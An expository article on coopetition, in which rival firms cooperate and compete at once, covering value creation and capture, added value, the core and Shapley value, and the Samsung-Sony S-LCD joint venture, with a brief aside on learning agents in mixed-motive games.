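# Coopetition: Cooperation Between Competing Firms, and Its Use as a Model for Interacting AI Agents

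## What is coopetition?

Apple and Samsung sell competing smartphones, and Apple also buys screens for its phones from Samsung. Management researchers call this kind of relationship coopetition, because the same parties cooperate and compete at the same time. Firms often need each other to make something valuable, and then they compete over who keeps the proceeds. Research on coopetition has grown, and *Coopetition Strategy* (Dagnino and Ritala, 2025) calls it a major subfield of strategic management, the branch of business research on why some firms do better than others.

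Apple's first folding phone, the Duo, is a recent case of coopetition. Apple unveiled it in September 2026, seven years after Samsung Electronics began selling folding phones. Analysts expect Apple to take 40 percent of this small market by the end of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Apple debuts its first foldable phone called Duo* (2026). Yet the Duo's folding screen comes only from Samsung Display, a subsidiary of Samsung Electronics. Samsung Display already ships about two-thirds of the world's foldable phone panels, according to Wang (2026) in *Apple's foldable debut set to further widen Samsung Display's OLED lead*. So when a customer picks a Duo over a Samsung phone, the Samsung group loses a phone sale and gains a screen sale. Apple is not comfortable relying on one supplier. It has spent years spreading its screen orders over several, because a buyer with a single supplier loses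 bargaining power, according to an analyst interviewed by Moon (2026) in *Why Samsung Display was Apple's only pick for the OLED touchscreen MacBook*.

### Origins of the term

Several people seem to have coined the word independently. A 1913 book on advertising by Paul Cherington records it in connection with the Sealshipt Oyster System, whose dealers were to cooperate for the good of the system while competing for customers in the same city. Ray Noorda used it around 1992 to describe the strategy of his software firm, Novell, and a business textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong credits him with inventing it. The word became common only after 1996, when Adam Brandenburger of Harvard Business School and Barry Nalebuff of Yale published *Co-opetition*, which applied game theory to business strategy for general readers. Brandenburger still considered Apple and Samsung among the most striking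 examples of coopetition in NYU Stern's *Professor Adam Brandenburger discusses partnerships between rival firms* (2019).

Armstrong (1997), in *Review of Co-opetition by Adam M. Brandenburger and Barry J. Nalebuff*, recognised most of the book's ideas from earlier work, where they had other names, and complained that it supported its advice with anecdotes of business success and failure rather than tests. Armstrong credited the book with one new idea, the "complementor", a firm whose product makes another firm's product more valuable. Armstrong had asked students for almost three decades to list the groups that matter to a company, and none had named complementors.

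In a separate line of work, Maria Bengtsson and Sören Kock studied how competitors in the same industry deal with one another. In *Cooperation and competition in relationships between competitors in business networks* (1999), they used close studies of two industries, rack-and-pinion gears and linings, to distinguish four kinds of relationship. Competitors may compete, cooperate, merely coexist, or both compete and cooperate, and a single firm can have all four kinds of relationship at once with different rivals. Their better-known 2000 article focused on the mixed kind and proposed that rivals tend to cooperate in activities far from the customer, such as development or purchasing, and to compete in activities close to the customer, such as sales.

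The two traditions define coopetition somewhat differently. Bengtsson and Kock limit it to "a situation where competitors simultaneously cooperate and compete with each other" (quoted in Walley's *Coopetition*). Brandenburger and Nalebuff also include a firm's dealings with suppliers, customers and complementors, since they all help create value and want a share of it. Apple and Samsung fit both definitions, while Microsoft and Intel fit only the broader one, in the years when Microsoft sold the operating system and Intel the processor for the same computers.

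### The value net

Brandenburger and Nalebuff's best-known tool is a diagram, the value net. It places one firm in the centre and sorts everyone it deals with into four roles: customers, suppliers, competitors and complementors. Customers and suppliers sit at opposite ends of a chain of purchases. Competitors and complementors are opposites too, and Brandenburger and Nalebuff (2024), in *Symmetry and the Sixth Force*, define them through willingness to pay (WTP), the most that a customer would give for something. Products A and B are substitutes, and their makers competitors, if

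WTP(A and B) ≤ WTP(A) + WTP(B).

Two products are complements if a customer would pay more for the pair than the sum of what they would pay for each alone, and substitutes if they would pay less. Suppose a customer would pay $900 for one phone alone and $800 for a rival phone alone, but only $1,000 for both, because a second phone adds little. The phones are substitutes, since $1,000 is less than the $1,700 total. If the same customer would pay $50 for headphones alone and $1,050 for the headphones with the first phone, the headphones and the phone are complements, since $1,050 is more than the $950 total.

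A similar test on the supply side compares how little a supplier would accept for serving two firms together with how little it would accept for serving each alone. This test helps show how one firm can hold two roles at once. Moon reports that Samsung Display committed 4.1 trillion won (about $3.1 billion) in 2023 to a factory for larger screens. Two laptop makers that order from a plant like that compete for the same customers, but their orders also spread the cost of the plant, so each may get cheaper screens because the other exists. They are competitors toward the customer and complementors toward the supplier, at least until the plant runs short of capacity and they begin to compete for screens as well. Mind Tools (2024), a management training site, gives a simpler example in which a firm and its biggest rival negotiate a bulk discount together. A firm can also hold more than two roles.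 According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the Japanese electronics company NEC has been a customer, supplier and competitor of Hewlett-Packard.

Scholars disagree about the place of complementors in this picture. Michael Porter, whose 1980 "five forces" model explains an industry's profits by its buyers, suppliers, rivals, possible entrants and substitutes, declined to add complements as a sixth force because strong complements can either raise or lower profits. Brandenburger and Nalebuff answer that this conflates direct and indirect effects. A complement's direct effect is always to make the product more valuable, but its indirect effects can raise or lower profits. For example, the delivery service DoorDash makes a restaurant's meals more useful to people at home, but it also makes the restaurant's location matter less, which increases rivalry among restaurants. Substitutes are ambiguous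 in the same sense, yet Porter counts them as a force. The reply is logically sound, but it does not settle which effect is larger in a given industry, a question Brandenburger and Nalebuff leave to evidence.

### Alliances, truces and cartels

When a firm in coopetition shares know-how to improve a joint product, its partner may also use that know-how to improve its own competing product and take the firm's customers. This risk does not arise in an ordinary alliance, where the partners do not sell competing products. For example, a phone maker and a bank that launch a payment service together may haggle over fees, but the bank will not use what it learns to build a better phone.

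Coopetition also differs from alternating between competition and cooperation. Airlines, for example, join alliances after a period of hard competition and compete again when they leave, often against their former partners. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing the Paradoxes of Coopetition*, by the strategy professor Andrew Shipilov and three colleagues, treats this "temporal separation" as one way to manage coopetition. But if coopetition requires cooperating and competing at the same time, temporal separation looks more like a substitute for it, because the airlines never do both with each other at once.

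The other arrangements that Shipilov and colleagues describe maintain both cooperation and competition. A company can assign the two to different units, as Apple and Samsung do when their supply-chain experts work together while their lawyers and sales executives fight. It can also assign them to different domains, as when manufacturers share the cost of early research in a consortium and then compete to reach the market. This works as long as the domains stay separate. In one study of standard-setting committees in the computing industry, firms became less cooperative when they had invested heavily in products that a common standard would make unnecessary. Instead of separating the two, managers can treat the same firm as partner and rival at once, which takes more of their attention. *Striking the right balance in tension management*, a study of small and medium-sized firms, sorts the literature's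 advice into the same two approaches, separation and integration, and attributes the tension to the conflict between creating value and appropriating it.

Coopetition differs from a cartel, whose members cooperate to limit competition between them, typically by agreeing on prices. A cartel's extra profit comes from its customers, without creating any new value. Partners in a legitimate venture can slip into acting like a cartel, and Mind Tools warns that competitors who discuss prices or customer contracts may be committing a criminal offence.

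### Creating value and capturing it

Value creation means increasing the total benefit available to the partners. Value capture, or appropriation, means obtaining a share of that benefit for oneself. In *The Added-Value Theory of Business* (strategy+business), Brandenburger and Nalebuff call value creation inherently cooperative and value capture inherently competitive, comparing them to baking a pie together and then dividing it.

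A made-up example shows the difference between creating value and capturing it. Two rival phone makers, A and B, each earn 35 on their own, or 70 in total. If they build a component plant together, they earn 100 between them, so the plant creates 30. That figure doesn't determine how they divide the earnings. Any split that leaves each firm with more than 35 is better for both than working alone, so A might end up with 40 or with 60. Suppose they agree on 50 each, and A then spends 4 on lawyers and negotiators, who win it another 10 from B. A now has 56, B has 40, and the total has fallen to 96. A has captured value without creating any. If A had instead spent the 4 on a better production process that added 10 to the plant's earnings, the total would have risen to 106. But A would have had to share the extra 10 with B. With an even split, A would have made a net gain of 1, compared with 6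 from hiring the lawyers and negotiators.

Real firms face the same gap between the size of the pie and their slice of it. From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, Microsoft had hardly any effective competition in operating systems for personal computers, and its customers and most of its suppliers had little power over it. Even so, Brandenburger and Nalebuff recount that Intel earned roughly as much per computer as Microsoft did. The microprocessor made the pie larger, but Intel's dominance of the supply limited Microsoft's slice. Brandenburger and Nalebuff reckon that Microsoft could have doubled its profits if many interchangeable chip makers had replaced Intel. In their account, what a party can claim depends on its added value, meaning how much the pie would shrink if that party left.

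### Games with mixed motives

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a set of actions open to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each player. A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best reply to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own action.

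Each of the two phone makers must decide whether to share its best engineers and know-how with the plant. If both share, they earn 50 each. If neither does, the plant adds nothing and each earns 35. If only one shares, the plant runs badly and the two firms earn 80 in total. The firm that held back gets 60 of that, because it has learned from its partner's engineers and kept its own secrets.

| | B shares | B holds back |
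|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 60 |
| **A holds back** | A 60, B 20 | A 35, B 35 |

If B shares, A earns 50 by sharing and 60 by holding back. If B holds back, A earns 20 by sharing and 35 by holding back. Holding back is therefore A's best reply in either case, and because the table is symmetric, it is B's as well. The only Nash equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each firm earns 35, although each would earn 50 in the top left. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story of two suspects whom the police question separately.

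It is also a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A and B both prefer 50 each to 35 each, but if only one of them can get 60, each wants to be the one who does. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and in a game of pure coordination the players want the same outcome.

Mixed motives do not always produce a dilemma. If a contract clause cuts the reward for holding back against a partner who shares from 60 to 45, and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, each firm does best by matching the other's choice. The game then has two equilibria, a good one in which both firms share and a bad one in which both hold back. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Because a modest change in the payoffs can turn a problem of temptation into one of trust, the analysis depends heavily on whether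 the numbers in the table are right.

Another of Armstrong's objections to *Co-opetition* was that matching a business situation to a game is difficult, which makes it hard to forecast how a strategy that succeeds in the game will do in the business. Armstrong suggested that acting a situation out might predict better, and cited an experiment on eight conflicts in which role-playing gave the correct outcome in 63.6 percent of cases, against 18.2 percent for people who only thought the problem through. Those people were not using game theory, though, so the experiment does not show how well a careful game model would have done. Armstrong offered game theorists a contest to test this.

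Computer scientists replace the firms with learning agents, which are programs that adjust their choices by trial and error. In each round, an agent picks an action, such as sharing or holding back, and receives a numerical reward, such as the payoff in the table. Over many rounds, it comes to favour the actions that have brought higher rewards. With a partner that always shares, it would earn 60 by holding back and 50 by sharing, so it would drift toward holding back. Two such agents could end up with 35 each. *Value Creation & Complementarity*, a web page on formal models of coopetition, also starts from the tension between creating value together and dividing it. Games in which interests only partly agree are useful to researchers of AI cooperation, because agents that all receive the same reward have no reason to exploit one another, and agents in a two-player zero-sum game gain nothing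 by working together. Two purchasing programs negotiating a delivery for different companies would have partly shared interests, because both companies would gain from the deal but each would gain more from a better price.

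## How do partners who are also rivals divide the value they create?

The two phone makers in the earlier example earn 35 each on their own and 100 together. Neither will accept less than 35, so neither can get more than 65. This maximum is each firm's added value, which is the total created with the firm (100) minus the total created without it (the other firm's 35).

In a deal between two parties, A and B, A's added value is the total minus what B would earn if the talks failed. With more parties the calculation changes, because if one leaves, the rest can still deal with one another. Brandenburger and Nalebuff illustrate this with the glass in laptop screens in their strategy+business article. No laptop works without glass, so glass as a whole adds an enormous amount of value. But several firms make it, and if one disappeared, computer makers would buy from the others at slightly higher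 cost. Each glass maker's added value therefore tends to be a few pennies per computer.

### The card game

Brandenburger taught the idea at Harvard with a card game, according to Barbara Presley Noble's review of *Co-opetition* for strategy+business. The professor keeps 26 black cards and gives one red card to each of 26 students. The dean will pay $100 for each pair of one black and one red card. The rules require each student to bargain with the professor alone.

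The 26 pairs are worth $2,600. Nobody can make a pair without the professor, so the professor's added value is the full $2,600. Each student's added value is $100, because one absent student means one fewer pair. The professor needs the last student's card as much as that student needs a black one, so being the only holder of black cards doesn't give the professor the upper hand. According to Noble, the expected result is an even split, with $50 for each student and $1,300 for the professor.

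If the professor removes three of the black cards, only 23 pairs are possible, the total falls by $300 to $2,300, and three students will go home with nothing. If any one student leaves, another takes the empty place and the total stays at $2,300, so every student's added value is now zero. A student who holds out for $50 will lose the deal to a classmate who asks for $40, who in turn can lose it to someone asking for $30. The professor can therefore expect a much larger share of the total. Even if the students don't give in completely, the professor makes more than the $1,300 from the original game at any price that leaves the professor more than $56.52 a pair.

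### Why added value is only a ceiling

If a player demands more than its added value, the other players are left with less than they could create without it, so they would do better to exclude it and deal among themselves. Brandenburger and Stuart (1996), in *Value-Based Business Strategy*, showed that under certain conditions a firm can capture no more than its added value. The main condition is unfettered competition, meaning that the other players are free to regroup. A long contract or a factory that only one partner knows how to run can prevent them from regrouping.

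This ceiling often allows many different divisions. In the 26-card game the added values sum to $5,200, twice the money available, and any price between $0 and $100 for a red card is compatible with them. These divisions form what game theorists call the core, the set of divisions in which no group of players could do better by leaving and dealing only with one another. With 26 black cards the core is very wide, but with 23 it contains only one division, in which the professor gets everything. Where the core is wide, the outcome also depends on each player's ability to capture the value that competition has left open to negotiation, which *Estimating Value Creation from Revealed Preferences* calls residual bargaining ability.

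The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, specifies one division. The calculation assumes that the players arrive in random order and that each receives whatever it adds to the total on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders. Phone maker A adds 35 if it arrives first and 65 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 50. With two players, each always receives what it would earn alone plus half of the synergy, the value that exists only because they act together. Each partner's bargaining share, its fraction of the synergy, is therefore one half.

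*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) lists the properties that make the Shapley value appealing. It divides the whole total among the players, gives identical players equal amounts, and gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing. It is also additive, so a player's amount in two games combined is the sum of its amounts in each. These are reasonable requirements for a fair division, but they do not show that partners will actually divide value this way. Pant and Yu add that bargaining power, dependency and contracts also affect who gets what.

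Applied to the card game, the Shapley value leads to a very different view of the missing cards:

| Black cards | Total value | Professor's range in the core | Professor's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | $2,600 | $0 to $2,600 | $1,300 |
| 25 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $1,296 |
| 23 | $2,300 | $2,300 | $1,278 |

Compared with an even split of the original prize, the professor who discards three cards loses $22 under the Shapley value but gains $1,000 under the core. The Shapley value gives a lower figure because it averages over every order of arrival, including those in which the professor arrives when only a few students are present and red cards are scarce. The core also has the odd result that a single missing black card reduces all 26 students' shares to zero. In a real classroom with one student too many, the outcome would probably be less extreme, since that student would have to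 find and undercut the others. The core seems the better guide where parties can easily switch partners. For two firms that have already sunk their money into a shared factory and can't switch, something like an even split of the synergy is a more natural starting point.

### Moves before the bargaining

The professor discards cards first and bargains afterwards. *Biform Games* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 2007) turns that sequence into a general model. Each player first chooses a strategy, such as how much capacity to build or whether to enter a market. Each combination of strategies leads to a different bargaining situation, in which the players negotiate freely over the value their choices have made possible. The modeller computes the core of each situation and notes the least and the most that each player could get there. Each player's confidence index, a number between 0 and 1, then converts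 that range into a single expected payoff. A player with an index of 0.5 expects the middle of the range, and a player with an index of 0.9 expects an amount near the top. With these payoffs, the initial choice of strategies can be analysed as an ordinary game.

In one example from Brandenburger and Stuart, a supplier can serve only one of two firms, at a cost of $1. Customers would pay $9 for the strong firm's product and $3 for the weak firm's. The strong firm will win the supplies but must pay at least $3 for them, because the weak firm would bid that much, so the supplier makes between $2 and $8. Suppose the supplier spends $1 on putting its own brand on the product, which raises what customers would pay the weak firm from $3 to $7 but doesn't help the strong one. The weak firm still loses the bidding, and the total value after the expense drops from $8 to $7. But the supplier now makes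 between $5 and $7, which is better for any supplier with a confidence index below 0.75.

Brandenburger and Stuart suggest that this may be one effect of the "Intel Inside" campaign, in which Intel paid part of the advertising costs of computer makers that displayed its logo. Intel had spent $500 million on the campaign by 1993. IBM, whose own brand was strong, left the campaign in 1994 and rejoined in 1997.

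Another of their examples is closer to that of rivals who share a technology. Two firms can each make two units of a product at no cost, and there are three buyers, who would pay $4 for the current version and $7 for a new one. Developing the new version costs a firm $5. If neither firm develops it, there are four units for three buyers, so the price falls to zero and the firms earn nothing. If one firm does, it can charge $3 for each of its two units, because the new version is worth $3 more to buyers, and it makes $1 after development costs. If both do, the price falls to zero again, and each firm loses $5 while the buyers get a $7 product for free. Competition passes the value of whatever both firms can offer on to customers, so a firm keeps only the value that it alone can add.

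Players who seek a larger share can shrink the total, but Brandenburger and Stuart prove that an equilibrium always yields the largest possible total if three conditions hold: the players' added values sum to the total, no player's move changes what the others could create without that player, and whether a move raises or lowers the total does not depend on what the others do. The 26-card game violates the first condition, which is why a player can gain by destroying cards. Rivals will often violate the second, because a firm can profit by damaging the others' alternatives. Noble retells a case from *Co-opetition* in which the entrepreneur Robert Taylor, who was launching a liquid soap, bought 100 million dispenser pumps. The resulting shortage kept Procter & Gamble and other larger competitors from copying the product.

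Chiambaretto, Maurice and Willinger (2020), in *Value Creation and Value Appropriation in Innovative Coopetition Projects*, object that two-step models miss what is distinctive about coopetition. A firm in a joint project has a limited budget and a limited number of engineers, and it must decide at the same time how much of each to use for the common product and how much for its own advantage. A model in which firms compete first and cooperate afterwards removes this dilemma, because each step can be solved separately. The paper instead uses a contest model, in which each firm's share depends on its appropriation effort relative to the others'. The objection is fair for the daily running of a venture but weaker for large early decisions, such as what to contribute and what to withhold, because partners make those before they know how the bargaining will go.

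### Common benefits, private benefits and the learning race

Partners in an alliance divide the value they create together, but each can also gain from the alliance separately. In a 1998 paper on learning alliances, Tarun Khanna, Ranjay Gulati and Nitin Nohria distinguished common benefits, which all partners share, from private benefits, which one partner earns alone by applying what it obtained from the alliance to its other business. Cheaper components for both phone makers from their plant are a common benefit, while a coating technique that A's engineers learn from B's and use in A's cameras is a private benefit. A firm with more of its business outside the alliance has more places to use what it learns.

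Private benefits can turn an alliance into a race to learn. A partner that has learned all it wanted has less reason to stay, and a partner that is still learning stands to lose if the other leaves early. Each therefore has an incentive to learn faster than the other, even if that means taking people off the joint work. This incentive is strongest when private benefits are large relative to common ones.

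Gary Hamel had reached a similar view in 1991 from a close study of nine international alliances. Some partners set out to learn the other's skills, while others wanted only access to them. Hamel argued that how much a partner learned depended on whether it meant to learn, how open the other was, and how well it could absorb what it saw. As one side learned, its bargaining power grew. Hamel concluded that a long-lived alliance isn't necessarily successful, since a partner may stay because it has become too dependent to leave.

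To illustrate this shift, suppose that A learns enough in the venture to earn 48 alone instead of 35, while the joint total stays at 100. B's added value drops from 65 to 52. B can still earn only 35 alone, so the remaining synergy is 17, and an even split of it gives A 56.5 and B 43.5, where before each had 50. Because the two are rivals, A's better phone may also take customers from B. If that reduces what B could earn alone to 30, the synergy is 22, and an even split gives A 59 and B 41. A has then gained 9 at B's expense, although the venture earns no more than before. If B had learned equally well and neither had hurt the other, each could earn 48 alone and they would still split the 100 evenly. But only 4 of the 100 would depend on their staying together, so a modest quarrel could end the venture.

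Bargaining power also depends on what other partners a firm could work with. Dovev Lavie's 2007 study of alliances in the American software industry found that firms captured less value when their partners had more bargaining power than they did, especially when many of those partners competed in the same industry. This fits the phone example, but Lavie studied whole portfolios of alliances, so the result does not show how the partners in any particular venture divided their gains.

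### How partners take a larger share

Absorbing a partner's know-how is the hardest form of appropriation to police because it looks the same as cooperation. An engineer has to understand the partner's process to make the joint production line work, and will still understand it after returning to the parent company. The partner still has its know-how, and the engineer may not have broken any contract.

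A partner can also run a private team alongside the joint one. Chiambaretto and colleagues distinguish two cases. Astrium and Thales cooperated fully on a satellite programme called Yahsat while competing for other satellite contracts, so each had to divide its engineers between the common project and separate work. In the second case, the partners compete over the joint product itself. They develop a common core together, and each has another team working on features to make its own version sell better. Customers may value these features, so private work is not always a pure loss to the total, as legal fees are.

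A firm may also hold back less visibly, by sending competent but replaceable people to the venture and keeping its best engineers at home. The partner will struggle to prove this, because only the firm knows who its best engineers are. If both firms do this, they are in the bottom right cell of the earlier table, where neither shares and the plant adds nothing.

Partners can move money between themselves more directly through transfer prices, the prices at which a venture sells to its own parents. Suppose A and B each own half of a plant that sells them 100 panels. If each buys 50, a price increase of $10 per panel costs each parent $500. It also raises the plant's profit by $1,000, which returns $500 to each owner, so neither gains or loses. But if A buys 70 panels and B buys 30, the increase costs A $700 and B $300. Each still gets $500 back, so A loses $200 and B gains $200. The partner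 that buys more than its ownership share therefore wants low prices, and the other wants high ones. Partners can avoid much of this conflict by matching purchases to ownership, at least while both want the same number of panels.

Firms have several defences against losing what they know. Paavo Ritala and Pia Hurmelinna-Laukkanen, in a 2009 article on innovation between competitors, argued that partners create value collectively but appropriate it individually, so a firm needs its own means of protection before it can safely share. Patents let a firm show a partner a technique without leaving the partner free to use it elsewhere. Secrecy works for steps that the partner never needs to see. Tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily write down, is hard for a partner to copy, but a firm can lose it when employees leave, so firms also try to limit staff turnover.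 All of these defences hinder the common project. For example, a plant whose engineers may not discuss the process will probably produce more faulty panels.

### Samsung and Sony's panel venture, 2004 to 2011

S-LCD, a joint venture between two large rivals to make liquid-crystal display (LCD) panels for televisions, illustrates most of these forces. Gnyawali and Park (2011) used it as their exemplary case in *Co-opetition between giants*, and Pant and Yu later fitted a simulation to it.

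Sony was a leading television brand that had fallen behind in flat screens. Samsung sold televisions too, but it also made panels, and a partner could share the cost of an expensive new factory and take half of its output. In September 2003, Gyeonggi Province's *Samsung and Sony Establishes LCD Joint Corporation* reported that the two had been negotiating for six months. Samsung would contribute only part of its LCD division, so it would still make panels outside the venture. Sony also planned to develop the next generation of displays on its own, according to *Sony, Samsung team on flat TV screens*. Its chairman, Nobuyuki Idei, expected those displays to emit their own light, which LCD panels do not.

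Samsung and Sony founded S-LCD on 26 April 2004 at Tangjeong in South Korea, with a capital of 2.1 trillion won. Samsung held 50 percent plus one share and Sony 50 percent minus one share, according to the company release reprinted in Hartware's *Establishment of A Joint Company for Amorphous TFT LCD Product Production*. Sony reported investing $1 billion and said that the chief executive came from Samsung and the chief financial officer from Sony. The extra share gave Samsung a majority, while the finance post presumably gave Sony a close view of the costs. Semiconductor Digest reported a planned output of 60,000 panels a month. The partners' announcement counted substrates, large sheets of glass that are each cut into several panels, so the number of television screens may have been higher.

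The plant's first shipment, with panels for both parents, left on 19 April 2005 (S-LCD, 2005). In April 2006 the partners agreed to add a line for larger glass sheets, about 2.2 by 2.5 metres (Sony, 2006), and it began operating in August 2007. In April 2008 they signed a contract for another such line at a cost of about 1.8 trillion won (Sony, 2008).

Both companies put these panels into televisions that competed in the same shops. When the factory building was completed in 2004, the Sony executive Ken Kutaragi said that Sony would add its own signal processing, device technology and design (*S-LCD Amorphous TFT LCD Manufacturing Building Completed for 7th Generation LCDs Equipment*, 2004). Chiambaretto and colleagues, drawing on Gnyawali and Park, report that teams from the two firms developed LCD technology together while other teams worked on features meant to make Sony's sets better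 than Samsung's. The example of the two innovating firms would lead us to expect this, since a good panel gave both companies an advantage over television makers that lacked one, but gave neither an advantage over the other.

It is harder to say which firm gained more from the venture. Asian Management Insights' *Team of Rivals* credits it with helping Sony launch its successful Bravia brand, and says that Samsung became a leader in panels and made huge profits with support from Sony's technology. In the terms used above, cheap panels for both firms were a common benefit, and whatever Samsung learned and applied in its other panel factories was a private one. Samsung had more room for such private benefits because Sony had no other panel factories. Gnyawali and Park conclude that a firm's skill at coopetition helps it gain a proportionately larger share of the benefits. That is plausible,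 but with only one pair of firms it is difficult to separate the effect of skill from the effect of Samsung already making panels.

Sony also looked for another source of panels. In July 2009 it agreed to join Sharp in a venture for large panels and to raise its stake to as much as 34 percent by April 2011. A second supplier would have improved Sony's position if it ever left S-LCD, and so reduced Samsung's added value. But Sony and Sharp suspended the further investments in April 2011, according to Sharp (2011), and a year later Sharp listed Sony's holding at 7.04 percent.

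By then, panel prices were falling amid a massive oversupply and Sony's television business was losing money, though half of S-LCD's output still went to Sony, as What Hi-Fi?'s *JAPAN/KOREA* reported shortly before the venture ended. *Sony, Samsung dissolve panel joint venture* (Kageyama, 2011) reports that the companies announced on 26 December 2011 that Samsung would buy all of Sony's shares for about 1.08 trillion won, or $935 million. S-LCD's capital had grown to 3.3 trillion won, so Sony received about two-thirds of the face value of its half. This comparison leaves out the panels and any profits Sony had received over the years, so it doesn't measure Sony's total return.

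Sony expected to write off about 66 billion yen on the shares, according to the release reprinted in Electronic Specifier's *Sony and Samsung shift to new LCD panel business alliance*. It would keep buying panels from Samsung, now at market prices and without the cost of running a factory. Sony estimated that this would save about 50 billion yen a year, according to TechPowerUp's version of the release. At that rate, the savings would cover the write-off in about sixteen months.

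Sony's losses and the oversupply of panels are enough to explain its exit. Strata-gee's *Sony decides to stop sleeping with the enemy* (2011) links the exit to four years of losses at Sony. When many factories have panels to sell, each is in the same position as the laptop-glass maker, and a television company gains little from owning half of one. Samsung may also have learned enough to make Sony easier to replace, but there is little support for the idea that the exit was the end of a learning race. The venture lasted more than seven years and expanded twice, and Sony was the partner that wanted to leave, although Samsung had more use for what it could learn there.

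Much of the value that S-LCD and its competitors created probably went to neither parent. When the factory was new, the analyst Riddhi Patel predicted in Semiconductor Digest that it would help cut the average price of LCD televisions of 40 inches or more from about $8,000 to $1,500 by 2008. In *Welfare Gains from Product and Process Innovations*, Igami, Kusaka and colleagues (2024) found that the LCD industry's investments in technology from 2001 to 2011 brought high returns to society as a whole but low returns to most of the firms that made them, because the sunk costs were so large.

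## Does cooperating with competitors pay?

Cooperating with competitors seems to pay on average, but results vary widely. The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 86,374 firms in 49 samples. Firms that cooperated with competitors performed better than firms that did not, but the intensity of coopetition had no significant relationship with performance. The link between coopetition and innovation depended on the industry.

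Individual studies point in both directions. Le Roy and Czakon (2016), in *Managing coopetition*, list more than a dozen, including these:

| Firms studied | Measure | Result of cooperating with competitors |
|---|---|---|
| European biotechnology firms | Technological diversity, new products | Higher |
| Innovating Dutch firms | Labour productivity, sales per employee | Higher |
| Small Turkish firms | Overall performance | Higher |
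| Flemish start-ups | Radical innovation | Higher with continuous alliances |
| French football clubs | Economic and sporting performance | Economic higher, sporting no better |
| Airlines | Productivity and profitability | Productivity higher, profitability no better |
| Spanish manufacturers | Newness of innovations | Lower |
| Global information technology and telecoms firms | Overall performance | Lower with many alliances inside a group of competitors |

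Le Roy and Czakon report the direction of each result but not its size, so "higher" could mean a large gain or a trivial one.

The split results for airlines and football clubs have plausible explanations. If several airlines cut their costs together, competition can force them to pass the savings on to passengers, just as competition between two innovating firms gave buyers the value of the new product in Brandenburger and Stuart's example. In football, one club can climb the league table only if another drops, so cooperation can raise every club's income but not every club's position.

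Evidence on market performance and share prices is more favourable. Le Roy and Sanou (2014) found that coopetition improved market performance more than either pure competition or pure cooperation. Chiambaretto and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2015) as finding that coopetition has a positive effect on stock-market performance. But share prices reflect what investors expect an alliance to earn, which may differ from what it eventually earns.

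Accounting profits look worse, at least early on. Among listed companies that entered joint ventures within their own industry between 2010 and 2016, the ventures lowered return on assets (profit divided by the value of what a company owns) one year later, on average. This result is based on 825 observations, each covering one company in one year. One year is a short time to judge a venture that has to build a factory. S-LCD shipped its first panels almost exactly a year after Samsung and Sony founded it, so a one-year measure would have captured the cost of the plant and almost none of its benefits.

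The relationship may also be curved. Luo, Rindfleisch and Tse (2007) found that financial performance rose with the intensity of a firm's alliances with competitors up to a point and then fell. (Le Roy and Czakon describe this result as a fall and then a rise in innovation.) According to *The Dark-Side of Coopetition*, earlier work had suggested a straight, rising line. If performance does rise and then fall, a straight line fitted to the data can slope up, slope down or lie flat, depending on how intensely most of the sampled firms cooperate with competitors. That could explain some of the contradictory findings, and perhaps why the meta-analysis found no effect of intensity.

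### The balance hypothesis

Many researchers believe that coopetition works best when competition and cooperation are balanced. The main statistical test is *Walking the tight rope of coopetition* (Park, Srivastava and Gnyawali, 2013), which studied semiconductor firms using SDC Platinum, a commercial database of corporate deals. It measured competition by market commonality, which is how much a firm and its partners operate in the same markets. It measured cooperation by repeated ties, which is how many times the same firms had formed alliances with each other.

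Some researchers expected moderate competition between partners to be better for innovation than very high or very low competition. *Nuances in the Interplay of Competition and Cooperation* (Gnyawali and Ryan Charleton, 2018) explains why competition can both help and hurt. Rivals face similar problems, so one can probably use what the other has developed with little adaptation. For the same reason, a rival is unusually able to exploit anything that leaks, which makes firms afraid to share.

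Park and colleagues found that competition and cooperation each had a positive but uneven relationship with innovation. Firms with balanced coopetition, meaning high cooperation and only moderately high competition, innovated more. In a companion paper, *Impact of coopetition in the alliance portfolio and coopetition experience* (2014), they found that experience of coopetition was also associated with more innovation and strengthened the benefit of balance.

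Chiambaretto and colleagues object to the 2013 paper's measure of balance, which multiplies the competition score by the cooperation score. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a firm with 0.6 on each gets 0.36, while a firm with 0.9 on competition and 0.45 on cooperation gets 0.405, so the lopsided firm looks more balanced. Between two firms with the same total, the more even one scores higher, but the measure also rises with the overall amount of competition and cooperation.

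A positive result for the product of cooperation and competition mainly shows that the two reinforce each other. For example, overlapping markets might help innovation more when the partners have worked together before. The result doesn't show that an even balance between them matters. Such a balance is also hard to define, since there is no obvious number of past alliances that equals a 60 percent overlap in markets.

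Their second objection is that Park and colleagues measured balance for the whole firm rather than for each alliance. Suppose a firm has two alliances, one scoring 0.9 on competition and 0.1 on cooperation, and the other the reverse. The firm averages 0.5 on both and looks perfectly balanced, although neither alliance is. A doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, *The Effects of Coopetition and Coopetition Capability on Firm Innovation Performance* (2011), partly answers this objection. It also covers semiconductor firms, and it tested balance both for pairs of partners and for a firm's whole set of alliances. Balance was associated with more innovation at both levels.

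Neither level of analysis shows what partners do inside an alliance. Two firms can sell in the same markets and sign five agreements with each other while both keep their best engineers off the joint projects. Firms also tend to return to partners with whom an earlier project went well, so in a count of repeated ties, some of the apparent benefit of cooperation may be the effect of past success. The dissertation counts three kinds of coopetition-based innovation: joint innovation, the application of shared knowledge, and innovation in the partner's own technical areas. A firm could score well on the third by learning its partner's business, a private benefit that may come at the partner's expense.

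### Why the findings conflict

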